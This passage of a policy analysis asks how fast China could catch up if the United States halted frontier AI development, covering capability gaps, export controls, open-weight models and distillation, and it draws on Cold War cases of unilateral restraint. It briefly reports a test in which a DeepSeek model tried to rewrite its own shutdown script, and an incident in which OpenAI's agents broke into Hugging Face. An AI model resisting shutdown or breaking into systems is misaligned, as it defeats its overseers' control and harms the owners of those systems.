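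The follower's own precautions then matter far more. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. If it learned at the full rate, the unilateral pause would reduce the risk to 62%. If it still learned at half the rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A leader that paused alone would therefore have good reason to share its safety research.

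The two worst results in the table come from rules that look sensible for a country with no rival. The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, for example 1% a month for each company, because it slows development late, when models are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. In Gan's simulation with no rival, a ceiling cuts the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and a rule that only older models may do AI research cuts it to 68%. But if a follower is racing, the leader stays near the top of the scale while the follower catches up, and the world spends longer with two highly dangerous programmes. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better.

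The result weakens the case for a rigid ceiling more than the case for the proposal, because the AI Futures Project suggested relaxing the ceiling if China accelerated.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

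Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding and upset the belief that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. The article's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

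Other assessments of Kimi K3 were less favorable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. By late November the gap seemed to have started widening. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase it to nine months.

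Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because analysts measure the gap in different ways. New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the American model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth curve through all the American scores, and that each choice gives a different number of months.

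Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%, the lowest on record. Even a gap this small may not mean parity. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scores about 152 and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a 3% difference would equal about four months of progress. Stanford's scores are on a different scale, so this conversion only illustrates that a small percentage can represent a lead of months.

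A month of lead may also represent more progress than it used to. Epoch found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were eight index points and four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would have taken about seven months. If the frontier is speeding up, a follower would need longer to make up each month of lead after a halt.

The next table applies Gan's simple formula to three of the measured gaps.

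| Raw lead | Catch-up time without diffusion | If diffusion supplies half of progress | If diffusion supplies 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months (Ahmed's upper figure) | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |

The diffusion share, meaning the part of a rival's capabilities that derives from the leader, matters about as much as the raw lead and is much harder to measure. In the December 2026 post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the useful question is what the gap would look like if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes gains from distillation,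 espionage, smuggled chips and the use of American models as research assistants.

This division differs slightly from the one in Gan's formula. Smuggled chips and American models both speed up the follower's own research, and would keep doing so after American laboratories stopped, provided the models remained on sale. So even if most Chinese progress now depends on the United States in some way, the part that would fade after an American halt is smaller than the part that depends on it.

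### Compute and export controls

The gap in compute gives a rough idea of how fast China could move alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which would give it a lead of one to two years. The measured gap between the two countries' models is mostly shorter. Alexander thinks advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, which would explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies have more compute than outsiders can count. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

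If the compute gap is tenfold, 12 months looks too long. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research moves as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. In two alternative cases with the same six-month raw lead, that figure is about 7% and 18%, and the follower catches up in 9.1 and 7.6 months respectively. If China has 10% of the leader's compute, it should catch up in between eight and nine months. This assumes that both countries use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to research.

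The estimate gets closer to 12 months if China has to rely on its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By the same method, a follower with 2% to 4% of the leader's compute would need roughly 10 to 12 months to catch up. Enforcement against chip smuggling and overseas access could give the United States a few more months of safety after a halt, even if Chinese companies kept learning just as much from American models.

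Looser export controls would shorten the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says export controls helped create a seven-month American lead. It warns that renewed sales of powerful chips could advance China's domestic AI compute by two to three years in 2026 alone. In an analysis Alexander cites, large chip sales would shrink the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, that change would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

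Alexander makes the comparison to show how little ordinary safety rules cost. The bills under discussion would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help cause mass casualties. Alexander puts the direct cost of testing at perhaps $25 million for a training run costing tens of billions. People at AI laboratories suggested that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and Alexander allows another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. Together these would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by the same conversion is a loss of three to six days. The argument is convincing for rules of this kind, but it does not apply to a halt, which stops all new training runs.

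Before or during a halt, the leader could also lengthen the follower's catch-up time by making its own work harder to copy. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Blocking diffusion helps the leader because it removes some of the follower's progress without strengthening the follower's own research. This is consistent with the table, where a higher diffusion share went with longer catch-up times, because for a given raw lead, a high share means that the follower's own research is weak.

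Anthropic claims in a paper that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they soon stopped chip smuggling, closed off China's access to foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupted distillation. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and complaints from Chinese executives about chip shortages. Anthropic competes with the laboratories these measures would hurt. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with the idea that the next two years will decide the contest. It also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already published a version of the paper's two scenarios in January 2025.

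Even if Anthropic is right, its figure is the raw lead American companies would have if they developed AI at full speed until 2028. With most diffusion cut off, a rival would need little longer than the lead itself to catch up. A government that stopped its companies after an incident in 2026 would have only the present lead, which is between half a year and a little over a year on most of these measurements.

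## What do open-weight releases do to a halt?

Catch-up time describes only the follower's best laboratory. If that laboratory catches up and publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run an equally capable model the same day. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so an American government that halted development would have to consider many people it could not order to stop.

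### Why nobody can recall a released model

When a company offers a model only as an online service, the weights stay on its servers, so it can turn away a customer, or withdraw the model or add a filter for every user at once. An open-weight model is a set of files that other people hold. The developer can take the files off its own page, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them.

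Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights doesn't get the developer's filters and has to build their own or do without. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

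A halt therefore stops new capability but leaves existing models in use. People can also improve those models somewhat by training them further on a special task, removing their refusals or connecting them to better tools, all with far less compute than a frontier training run. Hardware is the main limit. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. That excludes most individuals, but not companies, governments or well-funded criminals.

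### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
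| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

Open models' lag at release halved between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from about four months to two. But a model's lag is smallest on release day, and then grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, matching a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September.

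Broader measures show less change. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) found that the gap on one popular index had been shrinking since summer 2024 and would reach zero on that date if the trend continued. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the gap had stayed at just under five months throughout. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

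The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model for cybersecurity tasks, on par with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Suppose American companies had halted AI development in early December 2026. At the old pace, it would have taken about three months before anyone could download a model as good as the best American one on sale, and six to seven months before they could download one as good at hacking. If diffusion supplied 80% of Chinese progress, those times would roughly double under Gan's formula. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would add to the delay.

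### Who could carry on during a halt?

After a halt, the follower can still build on any weights the leader has already released. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 from Meta's Llama models, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. But the best open models are now Chinese. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a leading Chinese laboratory has little reason to start from it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Developers were also producing more new models from Chinese weights than from American ones. Chinese laboratories would therefore have few American weights worth building on if the United States halted, while American developers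 could keep building on Kimi and GLM if China did.

Users in the halting country can also switch to the rival's open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built annual revenue of more than $65 billion. Chan cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's open model Qwen.

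How fast users switch would depend on what the government stops. If it stops only training, American customers would still have the best models for the first few months and would switch mainly to save money. If it also takes the strongest models offline after an incident, customers would need a replacement that day, and the best one might be a Chinese model running on American servers. The halted companies would lose revenue that pays for data centres, which would make it harder for them to restart and give them a strong reason to lobby against the halt. The government could forbid American firms to host Chinese models, but Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

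Such a ban would not bind anyone abroad. Chan describes teams from Japan to Africa that build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Criminals would also keep their copies, and a company cannot block requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. Open weights help defenders as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM 5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). If a halt took American models offline, defenders might need models like GLM 5.2 even more.

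### How Washington answered DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 shows how the United States reacted when a Chinese open model suddenly seemed close to its own. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited it as a reason to tighten controls on chips, although he thought R1 was no better than the normal trend would predict. OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models.

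The alarm over R1 changed the political mood more than the law. It made the argument for racing more persuasive, but it did not start the turn against regulation, because Trump had already rescinded President Biden's safety reporting rules for AI companies as one of his first acts in office. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", in which it promised to remove barriers to AI development. That year the Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Americans would then have needed a government licence to use those laboratories' technology. By October 2026 the department had not listed them, though some governments had banned the DeepSeek app from official devices.

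*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that Washington drew the wrong lesson from DeepSeek. A state that is far ahead can expect to win the race, but one with an equal rival might well lose, so if it fears being dominated it should be more willing to call the race off. One objection is that AI may bring increasing returns, with each step ahead worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib reply that this favours racing only for a state that already has a large lead, because near a tie extra effort gains little and the rival can match it.

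American officials behaved more like the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which race harder when they discover they are close. The reaction to R1 is only indirect evidence about a halt, since both countries were developing AI as fast as they could. Still, if a Chinese company released a model as good as the American ones during an American halt, the pressure to restart would probably be at least as strong as the reaction to R1.

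### What the two governments allow

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. A White House official accused Moonshot of building it by distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Officials considered security warnings, limits on government purchases and an outright ban. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese experts attributed the push for a ban to American fears of losing a technological monopoly.

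The government had not imposed a ban by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Members of Congress had proposed narrower rules. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that other companies build on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from at least ten Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with "derivative models" that other developers make by modifying or distilling them. Neither proposal had become law, and neither would stop an ordinary American business from using Kimi.

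China's government has encouraged open releases but wants more control over them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and controllability. Webster sees an unresolved tension between the two aims. Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 but evidently judged the risk acceptable. Open models win China foreign users and goodwill and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own hardware.

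Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches online activity closely and the best models need expensive equipment. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to do so.

China showed signs of tightening control over its AI in the second half of 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the commerce ministry's explanation of the proposal. China would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.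 Open-source releases would get automatic licences. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as would foreign access to Chinese models through websites and apps.

Soon afterwards, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An automatic licence is a light burden, but companies would have to report a release to the ministry, which would give Beijing a convenient point to intervene after an incident.

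Chinese companies have also become more careful about what they release. Under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, a model that is approved to run on the company's servers needs a separate approval before the company releases its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate for release with the strongest open model and with leading closed models. Later that month, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that MiniMax had left some capabilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, and offers them only to selected research institutions in China. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

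An American halt might make Chinese releases less open. Chinese companies give models away partly because they are behind and need users. A company with the best model could charge more for it, and its government would have more reason to guard it. DeepSeek's new policy could also make its releases less open. If closed American models stopped improving, DeepSeek's models would overtake them sooner and might then face stricter checks before release.

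### How much do Chinese laboratories depend on American models?

A laboratory distils a model by sending it a huge number of questions, collecting the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and training its own model to produce similar text. The laboratory doesn't need the original model's weights, so distillation also works on closed models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because a model could learn to do both from ChatGPT text on the web.

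The number of exchanges shows that Chinese companies wanted American outputs, but not how much those outputs improved their models. Chan testified that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and Z.ai adopted it. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1's release, so ideas have travelled in both directions.

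A follower can also learn from a leader without copying anything. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that longer reasoning produced better answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, competitors then put their effort into an approach they knew would work, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

### Would a halt slow China, or would it be futile?

*America First*, a newsletter essay written after Kimi K3's release, argues that the United States could slow China by slowing itself. If Chinese laboratories mostly follow public American models, slower American releases would leave them less to follow, and no treaty would be necessary. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. Others also think Chinese laboratories depend on American models, but conclude that a halt is futile because whatever American companies invent will reach China within months.

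Both conclusions are partly right. Leaks spread what the leader has already made, so a halt could not stop existing capabilities from spreading for long. But once the follower caught up, it would have to advance on its own, at a fifth of its earlier speed in Gan's main case. A halt would therefore do little about dangers from models like today's, but it could delay dangers that only much stronger models would pose.

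How much the halt slowed China would also depend on its terms. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their best models, Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them and using them for research. If the companies withdrew those models, they would cut off that help but send more customers to Kimi and GLM. *America First* suggests that American companies could instead release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally. That could preserve the American lead, but it would not be a halt, and China would have good reason to treat it as a trick.

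The argument that a halt would be futile is weaker where progress depends on more than knowledge. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these require industrial capacity and manufacturing skill. They expect AI to spread more easily, through papers, paid access and hiring. But the next generation of models will also need compute, and a laboratory that knows how to train one may not have enough chips.

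The measured lag does not show how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. A laboratory that copied everything would stay a few months behind, but so would an independent one that advanced at the leader's speed. The steady five-month lag Dborin reports fits either explanation, though it would be quite a coincidence if independent laboratories with much less compute had kept pace so evenly.

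*America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. A laboratory could estimate the part due to distillation by training two otherwise identical models, one with American outputs in its data and one without. Outsiders will have to rely on cruder tests. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced defences that, according to Zhou, cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on that text, the models they train from now on should fall further behind, unless they can get enough of it elsewhere, and Anthropic warned that distillation would move to less protected services. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably came out too soon after the defences to be a useful test.

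A Chinese model that gained an important capability before any American model would be better evidence of independence. MiniMax's M4 comes close because it broke cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, but American models had already found attacks of that kind.

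## What did rivals do when one state stopped a dangerous technology in the past?

No state has halted frontier AI development, so nobody knows how a rival government would respond. But on several occasions the United States or the Soviet Union stopped or limited its work on nuclear or biological weapons, and the other's responses ranged from prompt cuts to a secret build-up. Accidents at nuclear power stations also show how governments react to a disaster in another country.

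### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests, by the National Security Archive's count. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other two to do the same. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, describes President Eisenhower's anger at the timing. The Soviets had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, and they reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with its own previously announced series.

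Eisenhower did go ahead with the test series, and he added tests to it because he was thinking of stopping afterwards and wanted the data first. In August he announced that American testing would stop on 31 October, and both countries hurried to test before that date. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the moratorium was supposed to have begun. The United States did not resume testing in response. A government that announced an AI halt weeks in advance would give its companies, and perhaps its rival's, a similar reason to rush.

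Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about who would gain from a pause in testing. James Killian, his science adviser, thought it would favour the United States, which was ahead. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought it would be a military disadvantage that only political benefits could justify. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed the halt, since it was behind and had more to learn from further tests. In most of the AI race models, the follower has the stronger reason to continue.

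The moratorium lasted nearly three years, but confidence in it began to fall within months. Data from the last American tests suggested that seismic stations could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5 as experts had believed. The Americans therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how much Moscow had exaggerated its number of usable weapons.

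The Americans never found that the Soviets had cheated. In April 1961 US intelligence judged secret Soviet tests unlikely because being caught would have done Moscow too much political harm, though officials worried that the risk was growing. The American record was not quite clean, because in 1959 Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with nuclear yields below one pound of TNT.

At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept no more than three inspections a year. McDonnell finds that both governments then focused on making the other take the blame for the collapse. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing and did so two days later. The United States followed on 15 September, but it had prepared its tests so quickly that its scientists learned little from them. In its announcement, quoted in Realtime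 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, the United States complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". Both states had kept the ability to resume testing, but the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, had a better start.

### Osgood's proposal and Kennedy's pledge

In October 1961, a month after the United States resumed nuclear testing, the psychologist Charles Osgood spoke to a disarmament group at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported that he found some hope in the arms race because it showed that the great powers were prepared to respond to each other. If they answered threats with threats, he reasoned, they might also respond to conciliatory moves in kind.

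Osgood called the strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small conciliatory step, says what it would welcome in return, and takes the step without waiting for a promise. The step must be small enough that the state stays safe if the rival exploits it, but large enough that the rival cannot dismiss it as a trick. If the rival responds in kind, the first state takes a bigger step. If the rival takes advantage, the first state can reverse the step or retaliate in a limited way.

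Both superpowers had already tried unilateral gestures. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) explains that these had mostly failed because they were not part of a consistent policy, nobody announced them in advance, and the other side did not know what response would count. Governments had also used them as propaganda. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critical essay from the 1960s, describes a stricter rule, under which a step is genuine only if the state taking it demands nothing in return. The Soviet offer of March 1958 would fail that test, as would a conditional AI halt. A condition protects the state that stops, but it also makes that state's motives look more like bargaining.

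*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested GRIT in the laboratory. In the experiment, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that followed one of four programmed strategies. Under GRIT, the opponent declared a general intention to cooperate, announced each choice beforehand and retaliated somewhat when exploited. The other strategies included tit-for-tat, which copied the player's previous move, and a competitive strategy with deceitful announcements. GRIT drew the most cooperation. This supports the idea that announcements help when the announcer keeps to them, but the players, unlike governments in most cases, could see every move as soon as it happened and had very little to lose.

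Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book on the strategy. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (reprinted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*). Negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July that banned tests everywhere except underground. Bunn adds that the United States and the Soviet Union also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons.

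It is hard to tell how much the pledge achieved. Khrushchev praised the speech warmly, but the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Kennedy used the same speech to announce test-ban talks in Moscow, so the Soviets had agreed to negotiate before they heard the pledge. They also lost little by matching it, since both countries could go on testing underground and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

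But these advantages already existed in April 1959, when Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests and Khrushchev rejected the idea as deceptive. By 1963 both countries had completed large new series of tests, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. That shared scare may have mattered more than the gesture. This suggests that an AI incident that frightens both governments could lead them to accept terms that one of them had refused a few years earlier.

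### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

The Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered the United States a joint moratorium. The Reagan administration treated the offer as propaganda, and Time magazine called the Soviet freeze "rather self-serving". In December Mikhail Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Moscow had resisted inspections for 25 years, and disagreement about them had done much to ruin the earlier moratorium.

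The United States still declined to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised not to test until the next American test, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. A White House spokesman replied that nuclear weapons remained an important part of the American deterrent. The Americans went on testing, yet in August Gorbachev extended the moratorium to the end of the year. The United States thus learned that it could keep testing without immediately ending the Soviet pause.

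By December 1986, the Soviet government had counted 24 American nuclear tests since it stopped its own, and it said it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), an internal document published by the Wilson Center, proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987. The Soviets resumed testing that February, after the American test.

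The moratorium had most of the features that Osgood recommended. Gorbachev announced it publicly, made clear what he wanted in return, kept it up for a year and a half and offered inspections. Distrust partly explains the American refusal. A US government media analysis by FBIS (1986) concluded that Gorbachev's August extension was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan, though it also reported signs that the policy was puzzling people in the Soviet Union. But Reagan's first reaction to Gorbachev's disarmament proposals of January 1986 was positive, according to diary entries cited by the National Security Archive.

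A bigger obstacle to matching the Soviet halt was probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to defend the country against missiles. The Nuclear Museum writes that a test halt would have stopped its development. In the terms used for responses to an AI halt, the United States carried on. It already wanted to test before the Soviets stopped, and it kept to its plans afterwards, so we cannot conclude from the 24 tests alone that it exploited their restraint.

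### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to make comparable cuts, but the American government was ready to carry out almost all of its own cuts alone, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). The next day, bomber crews at 11 bases taxied their aircraft out of the alert areas (Koch, 2012). For the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

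Gorbachev responded to President Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts within eight days. An American delegation had just landed in Moscow to persuade the Soviets to make cuts of their own when the foreign ministry handed the delegation's leader the text of Gorbachev's speech. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Some of his concessions gave up nothing. He promised to take bombers off alert, but the Soviet Union did not routinely keep them on alert, and it had already planned to retire the submarines he offered to withdraw. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

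The American and Soviet governments both feared for the security of Soviet warheads. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and thousands of small, portable warheads were spread across republics that might soon become independent. Those republics would hand over the weapons more willingly if Moscow was going to destroy them rather than keep them. Both militaries also had less use for short-range nuclear weapons than before, and the Soviet economy was failing. Moscow might have made many of these cuts without an American example, although probably not within eight days.

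Nobody outside Russia knows how fully Moscow kept its promises. The initiatives included no inspections, and Russia's progress reports became less informative until the two sides stopped exchanging them. American officials whom Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success because they had wanted to make their own cuts anyway. That standard is sensible when a state would choose restraint even if its rival did nothing. A government that halted frontier AI could judge the halt that way only if it thought the danger from its own laboratories outweighed the loss of its lead.

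### Biological weapons and a secret build-up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years and converted the facilities. It then joined the Soviet Union and other states in a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and did not provide for routine inspections.

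The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war. American and British officials learned the details only after the director of one facility defected in October 1989.

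The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a state building up while its rival held back, but it is less clear that the build-up was a response to Nixon's decision to end the US programme. The Soviets had run their programme since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to create its second generation to between 1969 and 1971 and gives several reasons for it. One was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to win support for the field. The relevant Soviet documents remain secret, so historians cannot establish how much Nixon's decision influenced the Politburo.

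The Soviets may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working with the FBI and the US Army told Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas, says the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended.

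The American programme also helped the Soviets after it closed. Leitenberg finds that nearly every direction of later Soviet research could already be seen in American work before 1969. The Defense Department had also carelessly published technical details of its weapons, which the Soviets apparently copied. People have the same worry about AI, since a leader that stops cannot take back what a rival has already learned. This knowledge did not give the Soviets a decisive advantage, because their systems for delivering biological weapons could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal.

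### Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, many Western officials said the accident was not a warning about their own reactors, because the Soviet design had no full containment building and could become unstable at low power. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and had closed its last reactors by 1990, while neighbouring France kept building new ones. The Soviet Union restarted one of Chernobyl's surviving reactors within six months, and the last of them ran until 2000.

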